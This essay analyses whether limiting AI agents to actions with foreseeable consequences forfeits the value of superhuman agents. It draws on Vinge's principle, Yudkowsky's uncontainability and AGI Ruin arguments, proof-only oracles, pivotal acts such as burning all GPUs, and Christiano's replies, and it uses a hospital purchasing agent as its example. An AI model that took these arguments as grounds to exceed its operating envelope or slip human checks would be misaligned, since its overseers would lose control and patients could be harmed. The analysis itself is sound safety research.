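# The tradeoff between foreseeable consequences and the value of delegating to superhuman agents

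## What a bounded agent is and what its principals can foresee

An AI agent is a software system that plans and carries out a series of actions toward a goal someone has given it. It might search records, write code, send messages or buy things. Its *principal* is the person or organization it acts for, who sets its limits. Principals who let an agent act without asking usually want to know beforehand what it may do, and one way to know is to permit only actions whose consequences they foresee. A *superhuman agent* is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions better than the best people in a given domain. It is valuable partly because it can find courses of action that people would not have thought of, and limiting it to foreseeable consequences may exclude those. How much this limit excludes is disputed, and depends on where the value of such agents comes from and what people can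 foresee about a system that outperforms them.

Suppose a hospital group tells an agent to cut the group's spending on drugs. The agent can buy from a list of approved suppliers and place any order below $10,000 on its own. Everything else goes to the chief pharmacist.

### The operating envelope

The supplier list and the $10,000 ceiling make up an *operating envelope*: a set of actions or conditions, fixed in advance, within which an agent may act without asking. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a method for organisations that deploy agents, uses nearly the same term. Its envelope covers permitted and prohibited actions; the accounts, data, tools and counterparties in scope; limits on resources; the length of the mandate; and the conditions under which the agent must escalate a decision or lose its authority. *AI-GRACE* uses the label "Bounded Autonomous" for the level at which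 an agent carries out a defined class of consequential actions under such a mandate without approval for each one. At the level below, a person approves each consequential action.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) gives the idea a formal shape. If A is the set of actions open to the agent at a given moment, the envelope D contains those that pass four tests:

D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

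The tests are semantic (σ), evidentiary (ε), procedural (π) and institutional (ι). For an order of antibiotics, they would check, roughly, whether the order serves the task as the hospital meant it, whether the stock figures behind it are good enough, whether the purchase follows the required steps, and whether the hospital's rules allow it. The agent acts if the action is inside D, asks if it is at the boundary, and escalates or abstains if it is outside. Software often has to estimate whether an action passes, so the paper adds a probabilistic version in which a more severe action needs higher confidence on all four tests.

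The alternative is for the agent to ask a person every time. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes arrangements in which a person approves only critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that users cannot start a large task and walk away if the coding agent asks permission for every file it writes and every command it runs. Some decisions also cannot wait for a person. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on computer security, gives the example of isolating a machine that is leaking data. It proposes that an accountable person define the class of permitted actions in advance, so that the agent can act quickly within it and people can audit the actions afterwards. Every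 permitted action must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate, which is easier for a drug order than for a dose already given.

Asking people for permission is slow, and they often approve dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers in which each session's permission prompts included one plainly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, and the testers were not guarding their own code, so a hospital's pharmacists might well do better. Those caveats do less to explain the decline over a session. Ordinary users of the tool approve 97% of individual prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes.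 People reject plans for many reasons besides danger, but the gap is consistent with their examining a whole proposal more carefully than the hundredth prompt in a queue.

There are good grounds for setting limits beforehand, but the people who set them may not know what they have permitted. A *tight bound* is an envelope that permits only actions whose consequences those people foresaw; a *loose bound* also permits others. The hospital's envelope is loose, although it is short and easy to check. It permits two hundred orders for the same antibiotic in one afternoon, each for $9,900, which could empty a regional wholesaler and leave the next hospital short. It also lets the agent buy only from the cheapest supplier until the others stop stocking the drug. The people who wrote the envelope pictured single orders, not a series of them. Cuneo and colleagues guard against this by making the authorising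 decision cover sequences of actions, simultaneous actions and total exposure. IMDA adds a case in which nobody is trying to save money: one agent invents an inventory figure, and the agents downstream reorder far too much stock.

The group could tighten the bound with a weekly spending cap, a list of permitted substitutions and a guaranteed share for each supplier, but it would lose some savings. Tightness depends on what the people who set the bound had in mind, not on how small the envelope is. The same two rules might be tight when a veteran buyer writes them and loose when a new manager does.

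### Speed, numbers and quality of thought

It also depends on the agent. A clerk with the same permissions would never have got through two hundred orders in an afternoon. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superhuman ability, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares the three forms to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better ones.

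In the hospital, speed would mean reading every supplier's price list each minute. Numbers would mean a thousand copies of the agent, one for each ward's cupboard. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) points out that software can be copied together with its memory, so the copies could start with all the original's experience and keep sharing what they learn. Quality of thought would mean noticing a way to buy or use drugs that no pharmacist had seen.

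These advantages make different things hard to foresee. A *strategy* is the method an agent uses to pursue a task, as distinct from the consequences of carrying it out. An agent that is only fast or numerous can work entirely by strategies its principals know, though the effects of using a familiar strategy at an untried scale may surprise them. An agent that thinks better may use strategies that are new to them. The distinction isn't strict, because a thinker that is only fast may, with enough time, arrive at an idea that a better thinker has at once. In Bostrom's terms, the three forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is good at, but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually bring about the others.

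An agent that buys drugs better than the best human buyers is superhuman in the sense that matters to the hospital, even if it isn't the best at everything. Genewein and colleagues reserve "superintelligence" for a system that, in virtually every field, would outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem. They add that even this system would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

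### Vinge's principle

Chess is the usual setting for studying what a weaker party can know about a stronger one. The central idea is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it because he thought neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. An author would have to be as clever as such a character to know what the character would think.

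*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, applies this reasoning to Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move each turn could play at least as well by making the same moves. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue cannot predict all of its moves. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives the same argument as a proof by contradiction for any system smarter than every person.

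The proof rules out only predicting every decision exactly. Yampolskiy grants that people can still do better than chance. A novice will often guess correctly that the program is about to recapture a queen, but must miss at least some of the moves that make the program better. The proof does not establish what share of the program's moves those are.

A reader commenting on the Arbital entry objects that people could work out every Deep Blue move correctly by following its instructions by hand. The calculation would take an unfeasible amount of time, and the entry refers to prediction "without machine aid". The comment does show, however, that if an agent is superior only in speed, its principals could in theory work out each step, but not before the agent had taken it.

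The more confident people are in a chess program's strength, the surer they are that it will win and the less sure they are of its next move, even though the moves determine the result. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. On each turn, a human player estimates how likely Deep Blue would be to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. She therefore has the same expectations of both opponents on any single turn, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

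The difference between Deep Blue and RandomBlue shows when one of them plays a move she thought unlikely. Suppose she thought x was the best move and Deep Blue plays z. Deep Blue chooses the move with the highest estimated chance of winning, EU, so she now knows that EU[z] > EU[y] for every other move y, including x. She concludes that z is stronger than it looked and that her position is worse than she believed. If RandomBlue plays z, it is a poor move chosen at random, and her prospects improve. She can hold both beliefs because she knows the rules of chess but can't trace all their consequences. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book on AI risk, If Anyone Builds It, makes the same point about a newer engine, Stockfish 17.

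Outcomes can therefore be predictable when steps are not. If the agent is competent and does aim at a lower drug bill, the group can expect the bill to fall without knowing any of the orders in advance. But the hospital's case is harder than chess, because Deep Blue's programmers had settled what it was to aim at, and nobody is harmed by the way a game is won. Yampolskiy observes that endlessly many paths lead to any desirable state of the world and that most of them have bad side effects. So the group can be confident that the bill will fall without knowing whether the wards will face shortages. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes, argues that people can at least exclude whatever the laws of physics forbid, but that leaves a very wide range of possibilities.

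### Three grades of foresight

Foresight comes in degrees, because people who fail to predict a move may still be able to judge it when they see it. People *anticipate* a solution if they think of it before the agent proposes it. They *recognize* a solution if they could not have found it themselves but can see that it is good once it is shown and explained. They would not recognize some solutions even after seeing the whole design, because those solutions depend on facts they do not have.

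The standard illustration is a medieval household trying to keep cool. Its members might anticipate building the house somewhere with better weather. Suppose a visitor then suggests running water from the nearby river over the surfaces of the rooms. Even someone who had never thought of this would immediately see why it made sense, since everyone knows that river water is cold. Some would have thought of it themselves, and *strong uncontainability*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, counts it among the ideas a clever person of the tenth century might offer unprompted. People therefore differ in which solutions they can anticipate and which they can only recognize. Now suppose the visitor shows them complete and correct drawings of an air conditioner. The drawings would mean nothing to the household, because its members don't know how pressure relates to temperature or that electricity can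 drive a compressor.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. In the weak form, the agent may do things they did not think of, and the river water would qualify. In the strong form, it knows facts they lack and can use those facts to build strategies that they would not recognize in advance as successful.

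The hospital might encounter every grade. Its pharmacists anticipate a switch to generic drugs. They may not have thought of booking all patients who need a certain costly infusion on the same morning, so that what remains in one opened vial goes to the next patient. One sentence of explanation is enough for them to see the benefit, much as Go players came to appreciate AlphaGo's Move 37. The agent also proposes buying a more expensive antibiotic because it has inferred from patient records that the drug reduces the need for three other medicines. Nobody has described the mechanism, so the pharmacists can see only the higher price.

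Explanation can move a solution from one grade to another. The test in *strong uncontainability* is whether people would expect the strategy to work "without being told further background facts", which implies that telling them might be enough. A few physics lessons could convince the household that the air conditioner would work, and so could switching it on. The same entry leaves open whether explanation is always enough, since a superintelligence might find solutions that humans can't understand, just as a chimpanzee can't understand an air conditioner. Yudkowsky's doubts about plans that humans can check start from this possibility.

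The strong form may be common, because people only partly understand many fields, human psychology above all. History also supports this view, since people in the tenth century could not have set limits on what people in the twentieth would do, although they were the same species. The strong form is less likely in fields whose rules look settled. Chemistry, for example, is understood well enough that no intelligence, however great, should be able to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. The apparent absence of visitors from other stars is also weak evidence against undiscovered physics that would allow faster-than-light travel.

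The historical argument is the most suggestive of these, but it proves less than its proponents want. The twentieth century's advantage came from centuries of accumulated experiment, and a system that reasons better than people would still have to obtain the facts they lack. The hospital's agent could do so because it can read all the patient records.

### Rich domains

Whether an agent can surprise people depends on how much room its field of action leaves it. AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?* explains that tic-tac-toe has a ceiling on skill: an ordinary adult can learn perfect play, so a superintelligent opponent cannot surprise them with an undiscovered strategy. A *rich domain*, by contrast, is a field of action too complex for people to survey all the options or know all the rules.

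That definition joins two conditions, and sources differ on whether both must hold. The Alignment Forum's entry *rich domain* requires both a search space too large and irregular for people to find all the best strategies and mechanics that do not let them easily place absolute limits on what can happen. AISafety.info requires only one of them. The difference matters for chess on an abstract board, where nobody can survey all the options but the rules are completely known. Separating the conditions is useful because they correspond to the two forms of uncontainability. Having too many options to survey is enough for the weak form, while the strong form requires rules that people do not know.

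Size alone does not make a domain rich either. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes a rich domain as one where more computing power keeps finding improvements, large or small, over the best solution so far. Guessing a long random password is not a rich problem in this sense. Only one guess is right and the wrong ones give no clue to it, so a brilliant guesser has little advantage over a dull one.

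Real situations are seldom as closed as a game on paper. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a chess match in a real room: annoy the opponent, bribe the referee, move a piece while nobody is looking. The list only illustrates the claim, and most existing chess programs pose no such risk. Yudkowsky notes that a strong program is uncontainable to a novice on the board but quite containable off it, because the novice knows it will not reach out and upset the pieces. An operating envelope is meant to provide the same assurance by limiting what the agent is permitted to do. This is harder for the hospital, where the agent's permitted moves are themselves events in the world. An order form with a list and a ceiling resembles tic-tac-toe, but each order reaches a supplier who may respond by changing prices, dropping a product or calling the chief pharmacist.

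Yudkowsky points out that a system can be less competent than people overall and still be unpredictable to them if it searches a part of a rich domain that they have difficulty handling. He thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing strange things are of this kind. In one old example, an evolutionary algorithm, which improves designs by repeated variation and selection, produced a clock circuit by arranging transistors into a radio, though it was not better at engineering overall than the people who ran it.

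A strange order alone is therefore not a sign that the hospital's agent has seen something the staff missed. Deep Blue's unexpected moves worried its opponents because they already had reason to think it was the stronger player, whereas RandomBlue's were just mistakes. If a pharmacist finds that the agent has bought six months' supply of an obscure antifungal, she has to know whether it is more like Deep Blue or RandomBlue before she can tell whether the order was a good one.

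## The argument that tight bounds remove the benefit

The hospital group could spare its pharmacists such puzzles by tightening the envelope until it permits only orders whose consequences they have foreseen. The objection is that the group would then lose the thing it wanted a superhuman agent for. In numbered steps, the argument runs:

1. The benefit of a superhuman agent over people comes from solutions its principals could not anticipate.
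2. A tight bound permits only actions whose consequences its authors foresaw.
3. Unanticipated solutions have unforeseen consequences.
4. So a tight bound excludes the benefit.

Premise 2 restates the definition of a tight bound, so only premises 1 and 3 are open to dispute. Premise 1 is a claim about where the value of an agent comes from, and it may be true of one task and false of another. Premise 3 can be false because people can foresee everything that matters about a method's results without having thought of the method. Suppose the envelope lets the agent move appointments within the same week. The staff know what happens when a patient comes on Tuesday instead of Thursday, so they have foreseen the consequences of booking all the infusion patients on one morning, even if the idea never occurred to them. Premise 3 is more likely to hold when a plan works through a mechanism that people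 don't know about, as with the expensive antibiotic that reduces the need for three other medicines.

The group could instead loosen the bound, for example by letting the agent replace one approved drug with another whenever it expects total spending to fall. That rule would allow the antibiotic, but it would also allow a cheap blood thinner that saves money this year and sends patients back with internal bleeding the next. To write a rule that allowed only the first substitution, the staff would have had to foresee both. A bound loose enough to allow unforeseen good plans also allows unforeseen bad ones, which is the other half of the dilemma. The agent could choose a bad plan without being malicious. It might be mistaken about the blood thinner, or it might be pursuing lower spending exactly as instructed.

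### Where the argument comes from

Much of this reasoning appears in *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full range of human mental abilities or more. In item 28, Yudkowsky argues that if an AI is smarter than people in the domain where they use it, they cannot check every possibility it considers or see all the consequences of what it produces.

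In item 30, Yudkowsky argues that a plan people could not have made themselves must draw on something they did not know, if only that this series of actions leads to the result they want. They therefore cannot use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan will do. He concludes that an AI whose actions people could fully understand beforehand would be "much weaker than humans in that domain". He points out that people could not be sure of fully understanding beforehand even the actions of an equally intelligent human who was trying to fool them.

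The argument's weak step is inferring that people can't check a plan because they don't already know it works. Someone stuck on a chess puzzle doesn't know that a certain sacrifice leads to mate, but can confirm it within a minute of seeing the move. The argument in item 30 requires plans that depend on facts people still lack after seeing the plan. One example is the air conditioner in the medieval house, which Yudkowsky uses again in item 36.

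*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* records how eight people at Google DeepMind responded to Yudkowsky's list. All eight work on making AI systems do what their designers intend. Item 28 was among the items they agreed with most, and none of them commented on it. Item 30 was among the most controversial. One person rejected it because checking a solution is easier than producing one, and another because of the kind of task Yudkowsky had in mind. The sample is small and comes from one company, and some of the eight rated one-sentence summaries instead of the original items. Still, their answers suggest that people can accept the limits on foresight without accepting what Yudkowsky infers about useful plans.

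The other main source, the Arbital encyclopedia entry *Relevant limited AI* by Yudkowsky and alexei, describes a machine so restricted that people might know everything it could do. People give the machine a mathematical statement, and it may respond only with a formal proof. A simple checking program, whose code the machine does not know, reports 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it is not, then discards the proof. The machine sits in a shielded box. Arbital's *Safe but useless* adds that the machine could still withhold a proof for its own reasons, but that people could very likely trust a report of 1.

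Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* presents the proof machine as the endpoint of a conversation between Alice, who proposes an AI that only answers questions because that seems safe, and Bob, who replies that its safety depends on her ability to give it that goal and no other. (Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory is the standard set of axioms for mathematics.) The proof machine avoids Bob's objection because its safety does not depend on its goals, but the design that makes it safe also prevents it from telling people almost anything.

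It is also a counterexample to premise 3, because a tight bound on the output doesn't rule out an unanticipated solution. The machine may find a proof that no mathematician could have anticipated, yet only a single digit leaves the box, and people foresaw both values it could take. Yudkowsky and alexei object that the solution isn't worth much, because they know of no plan that would save the world just by telling people which theorems are provable. *Safe but useless* compares the machine to scissors whose blades are wrapped in foam rubber until they can cut only clay, when nobody knows how to do enough good by cutting clay.

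Yudkowsky and alexei treat this as an open problem. They ask for a task confined enough that people can survey the agent's options, but that still contains a trustworthy solution people could not otherwise have found. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* suggests there may be few such tasks. It proposes that, for any superintelligence with more complicated options than the proof machine's, people assume at least a one-in-three chance that they cannot contain its strategies in their minds. This working assumption leaves up to a two-in-three chance that a somewhat freer machine would still be containable. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky is firmer and denies that any task is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to suffice.

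### Pivotal acts and ordinary tasks

Both sources use "suffice" to mean being enough to avert a global catastrophe. In *AGI Ruin*, a *pivotal act* is a large task that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky's example is burning all GPUs, the chips on which most AI systems run. He does not recommend it, and offers it as a mild overestimate of how much power would be needed. The hospital's drug bill is too small to count by this standard, and so are most things that people want agents to do. Arbital's *Relevant powerful agent* gives the example of an agent authorized only to prove or disprove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and classes it as "not relevant".

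Premise 1 is close to true by definition for pivotal acts. Yudkowsky reasons that if people already knew how to stop every dangerous AI project, they could do it themselves, so they need an AI only for the part they can't work out. This reasoning doesn't apply to ordinary tasks, because people leave many things undone that they know how to do. The hospital's pharmacists know they could compare prices every morning and renegotiate old contracts, but they don't have the time.

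Ordinary benefits are also valuable when only partly achieved. A hospital that makes nine-tenths of a possible saving on drugs still gets most of the benefit, but a plan that stops nine out of ten dangerous projects may be worth little if the tenth goes ahead. A tight bound that rules out some of an agent's best plans could therefore make the agent useless for a pivotal act but still very useful to a hospital.

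The limits on foresight do carry over to tasks where the fate of the world is not at stake. Item 28 applies to any domain in which the agent is better than its principals. Loose bounds are still a problem, because the hospital cannot list everything they permit.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's list, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls the idea that averting a catastrophe would take a pivotal act misguided. He expects AI systems that do what people intend to reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, by demonstrating convincingly how dangerous other systems are, and by taking up resources and opportunities that a hostile AI might have used to grow explosively. None of these has to be decisive on its own. He also objects to the politics of many proposed pivotal acts, because a laboratory powerful enough to impose a limit on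 computer chips could impose anything else it liked, and governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks ordinary policy influence is much more likely to work than Yudkowsky allows, though it would still be an unusual success by historical standards.

Members of the DeepMind alignment team raised similar objections, and the need for a pivotal act was among the items they rejected most. They agreed that the period of acute danger has to end, but several doubted that a small group would end it with a single move. One thought that a strategy people could understand, carried out at human speed, would probably be enough, and others hoped that narrower AI systems could help people cooperate.

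Defenders of the concept of pivotal acts reply that its critics rely on generalities. The LessWrong post *pivotal acts means something specific* argues that the rule that complicated situations are seldom resolved all at once doesn't help anyone spot the exceptions, and that the arrival of AGI could be one. Another post, *pivotal acts might not be what you think they are*, widens the category by arguing that durably changing the minds of a great many people could also be pivotal. This weakens the link with premise 1, because if persuasion can be pivotal, the decisive plan need not involve any technology that people could not have foreseen. A superhuman persuader would, however, create its own problems of foresight.

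Christiano's reply drops the assumption of a threshold. If many partial contributions add up to safety, an agent under a tight bound can make some of them, so it keeps some value even when its best plan is out of bounds. But this doesn't show that familiar strategies would be enough. His own list of contributions includes alignment research, which consists largely of finding what nobody has thought of.

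### What a tight bound costs

In the strong version of the argument, all of a superhuman agent's benefit comes from solutions its principals could not anticipate, so a tight bound removes all of it. In the weak version, only some of the benefit comes from such solutions, and a tight bound removes that part. The numbered argument is the strong version, because "the benefit" in premise 1 means the whole benefit.

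The weak version of the argument, that tight bounds remove some of the benefit, is hard to deny. Ruling out options can never improve the best result available to an agent that chooses well, and it will usually make that result worse. *There's probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety* makes a similar general claim, that for almost any goal, and almost any agent that achieves it safely, some other agent achieves more of it unsafely. But neither claim shows how much is lost, which a principal needs to know when deciding where to set a bound.

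Let G be the total benefit the agent could bring with a loose bound, before subtracting any harm. Let s be the *foreseeable share*, the fraction of G that can be had by strategies the principals foresaw. A tight bound keeps sG and gives up (1 − s)G. If the expected harm is H under the loose bound and h under the tight one, the tight bound is the better choice when

sG − h > G − H, which is the same as H − h > (1 − s)G.

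A tight bound is worth having when the expected harm it prevents is larger than the benefit it removes. The strong version of the argument sets s at 0, while the weak version requires only that s be less than 1.

For example, suppose the hospital's agent could save $10 million a year, and the pharmacists foresaw the strategies behind 80% of that. A tight bound then gives up $2 million a year in savings. Suppose also that the chance of a serious drug shortage is 5% a year under the loose bound and 1% under the tight one. If a shortage would cost $30 million, counting harm to patients, the tight bound avoids an expected loss of 4% of $30 million, or $1.2 million a year, so the group does better with the loose bound. If a shortage would cost $60 million, the tight bound avoids an expected loss of $2.4 million a year, so the group does better with the tight one. The two bounds are equally good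 if a shortage would cost $50 million.

That break-even point depends heavily on s:

| Foreseeable share (s) | Savings lost each year, (1 − s)G | Cost of a shortage at which the bounds are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | $0.5 million | $12.5 million |
| 0.8 | $2 million | $50 million |
| 0.5 | $5 million | $125 million |
| 0 | $10 million | $250 million |

In the bottom row, an agent under a tight bound saves nothing. According to the strong version of the argument, a tight bound therefore amounts to not using the agent, and the group is really choosing between a loose bound and no agent. For pivotal acts, both sides of the inequality become enormous, because the benefit given up might be preventing one catastrophe and the harm avoided might be another. A small error in either estimate can reverse the answer.

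The formula also oversimplifies by assuming that a tight bound keeps exactly sG, the benefit of foreseen strategies, but tightness depends on whether the consequences are foreseen. The bound can keep more than sG, as when an agent rearranges appointments using an unanticipated strategy whose steps have foreseen effects. It can also keep less, as with the two hundred antibiotic orders, which apply a familiar strategy at an untried scale.

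Nobody can look up s in advance, because (1 − s)G is the value of ideas that people haven't had. The group could estimate it by having the pharmacists list every saving they can think of, letting the agent propose purchases for a few months without making them, and checking how much of the proposed saving was on the list. This trial would be cheap and fairly safe, but it would undervalue proposals like the antibiotic, whose merit nobody can see on paper. H is even harder to estimate, because past records contain few of the harms that nobody has foreseen.

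### A test in mathematics

Mathematics offers the clearest evidence for premise 1. In mid-2025, AI systems made news by matching the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that by early December 2026, AI systems and people relying heavily on them had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Generations of experts had worked on that problem, so it is hard to argue that they could have anticipated the solution and only lacked time.

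For less famous problems, a lack of time is a better explanation. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) describe OpenAI's October 6 release of results on 372 of the approximately 4,000 open problems it had posed to its model. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing, which they very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. Nobody could hire a team of specialists to spend a few days on each of 4,000 problems at that price. Some of the 372 may have been within reach of any good specialist who tried. But trial and error does not seem to account for most of them. Only 21% are counterexamples, which a machine can sometimes find by testing many cases, and the rest are mostly general proofs.

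The mathematicians whose fields were affected describe two sorts of surprise. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a note from Roman Sauer, who recognized a favourite technique of his in two of the solutions. The technique replaces a geometric space with a related object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer had not anticipated either use of it, and he thought the two problems could hardly be less related. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had a different experience with the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. She had worked towards a proof for much of her career. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes her calling the model's central construction "some alien craziness". She also suspects that a more natural proof exists, so the strangeness may come from this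 particular proof rather than the problem.

Premise 1 is therefore true of famous open problems, and it is fair to put their foreseeable share near zero. But an open problem is by definition one that nobody has solved, so a list of them leaves out everything mathematicians already knew how to do. Such a list selects for unanticipated solutions, as the definition of a pivotal act does. Counting the time AI saves mathematicians on routine calculations and searches through old papers would give a higher s for the same field. The hospital's task is mostly routine work like this, with some open problems mixed in.

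Mathematics also differs from purchasing because a program can check a formal proof, whoever wrote it, and a wrong proof does no damage while it waits to be checked. An unforeseen plan for buying drugs has no such checker, and its effects begin with the first order. Mathematics therefore supports premise 1, but it is also one of the fields where premise 3 is weakest. The results of 2026 make it more plausible that agents will find plans nobody anticipated in medicine or engineering, but they are weak evidence about what fraction of the benefit those plans will provide or how safely people could let agents carry them out.

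The same results bear on Yudkowsky and alexei's doubt that a proof machine would be useful. In October, Aaronson knew of no direct practical implications of any of the 372 results, and Alpöge's proof has not supplied a way to stop a dangerous AI. Judged by practical use, their doubt still stands. Aaronson does expect practical value eventually, once mathematicians understand the new ideas and can apply them elsewhere. The proof machine would prevent that, because it discards the proofs. For some problems, its single-digit output would have been worth very little. Hardly anyone doubted L = BPL, the conjecture that randomness gives no extra power to programs with very little memory, but people didn't know why it was true. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, takes as his motto the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that mathematics produces understanding and not just theorems.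 On that view, a machine that reports only what is provable gives up most of what mathematics produces in exchange for safety.

One possible use for an AI that outputs only a single digit is proving that other systems are safe. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro propose that AI systems produce machine-checkable safety proofs, which people could trust whatever the motives of the AI that found them. If engineers have already written the software that controls a hospital's infusion pumps, "this program never exceeds the maximum dose" is a theorem, and a trustworthy 1 confirming it would be valuable. If the AI also has to design the software, it becomes less confined, because the design must leave the box. People must also state the theorem correctly, which is manageable for a maximum dose but much harder for "no ward goes short", which depends on suppliers, patients and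 the weather. The proposal offers a use for provable theorems, but it is a research programme and not yet a way of averting a catastrophe.

The foreseeable share will also change over time. djbinder recalls that only a few years ago people were mocking the leading AI models for failing to multiply numbers consistently. A bound that loses the hospital little benefit this year may lose it much more after the next upgrade, if the new agent finds better plans and the staff's foresight doesn't improve. The share can also grow as the staff learn. Once the pharmacists have seen one morning of shared infusion vials, they can foresee the next and write it into the envelope.

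## How much value lies in doing known things faster and at larger scale

The numbered argument fails at its first premise if most of an agent's benefit comes from work that people already know how to do. Organisations leave a lot of this work undone because it costs more than it returns. Every pharmacist knows how to compare prices, but one who spends a paid hour finding a supplier who is $40 cheaper loses the hospital money. An agent that makes the same comparison for a few cents saves the hospital almost $40. If savings like this make up most of the agent's benefit, the foreseeable share is close to 1 and a tight bound loses little of that benefit.

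The value of each of these tasks is limited. If the group was right not to pay a pharmacist $60 to look for a saving, the saving was worth less than $60 to them. So the reply depends on either a very large number of small gains or cases where the old cost was a poor guide to the value. Such cases are common. The benefit may go to people who wouldn't be the ones paying, as with the security of free software that millions use, or there may be too few experts to hire at any reasonable price.

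More tasks become worth doing as agents get cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated in September 2026 that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling 13-fold a year. A check that costs the hospital $13 today is too expensive to run on every order, but at that rate it would cost $1 next year and become worthwhile without anyone discovering anything new.

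### Would a competent team follow the same plan?

We can distinguish familiar work from new ideas by asking whether a competent team with enough time and staff would follow the agent's plan. If it would, the agent has contributed speed or scale rather than a new idea.

"Enough time" can't mean unlimited time, because a team given centuries might make any discovery the agent makes, and then every plan would pass. The test works better if the team has to write its plan on the first day, using what its members already know, and uses the extra time and staff only to carry it out. The plan also has to be specific. Any mathematician could propose to prove a famous conjecture by trying every promising approach until one works, but that plan fits whatever the agent does, so nobody could learn from it what to expect.

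Fifty extra buyers at the hospital would compare prices every morning and renegotiate old contracts, so those savings pass the test. The shared infusion vials are less clear, since a team might or might not think of them in a planning meeting. The expensive antibiotic is harder to classify. Analysts could well have planned to search the patient records for drugs that reduce the need for others, so the search method passes, but none would have named that antibiotic beforehand, so the purchase itself does not pass.

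People who have already seen a good plan tend to think they would have come up with it, which biases the test towards a pass. The group could guard against this by asking buyers at another hospital to write down their own plan before they see the agent's.

### Skills learned on small tasks

Two of the disagreements in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* give reasons to expect that early powerful systems will mostly pass. In point 15, Christiano predicts that these systems will carry out impressive technological projects by combining skills they learned on smaller tasks with quicker feedback. The projects would be large collaborations, involving many people at first and fewer as automation proceeds. People could then follow the work much as they follow a big engineering firm's, where each job is familiar in kind and someone has documented how the jobs fit together.

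Christiano was answering Yudkowsky's claim that developers cannot train an AI on millions of safe tasks and then safely have it build nanotechnology. A commenter reads that claim differently, as saying that training on weak tasks produces either a system too weak for the large project or one that is dangerous because it has gained general intelligence. On that reading, the disagreement is about whether many small skills can be combined to complete a large project without a new, less predictable ability appearing along the way, which Christiano's prediction doesn't settle.

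In point 22, Christiano calls it "very unclear" whether AI systems will understand many things about the world that people don't. They might understand much the same things slightly better, or even understand less and make up for it with *serial speed*, the rate at which a mind completes steps that must be done in order. He thinks it quite possible that they will build most of their scientific knowledge through reasoning and inquiry that people would recognize. Because they are fast and cheap, they could transform the world well before they had superhuman understanding of most of it.

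He originally added that such systems would make human contributions to alignment research obsolete, but withdrew this when the commenter questioned it. He still expects the systems' contribution to be large relative to people's, but with significant room for people to add to it. This concession matters because people would have little left to add if speed and low cost were enough for research.

Researchers can sometimes measure how much an AI system gains from speed by limiting how fast it can act. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, beat the professional player Grzegorz Komincz 5–0 in matches that DeepMind showed in January 2019. It averaged fewer actions per minute than he did, but critics pointed to bursts of precise moves in battle that no human could match. It could also see all the visible parts of the map without moving a camera. *Grandmaster level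 in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) describes a later version that had to use a camera view and was capped at 22 actions in any five seconds. That version ranked above 99.8% of the game's officially ranked human players, so most of its skill did not depend on fast clicking. It is less clear whether it was still better than the very best players. The comparison between the two versions is also rough, because DeepMind had changed the training as well as the cap.

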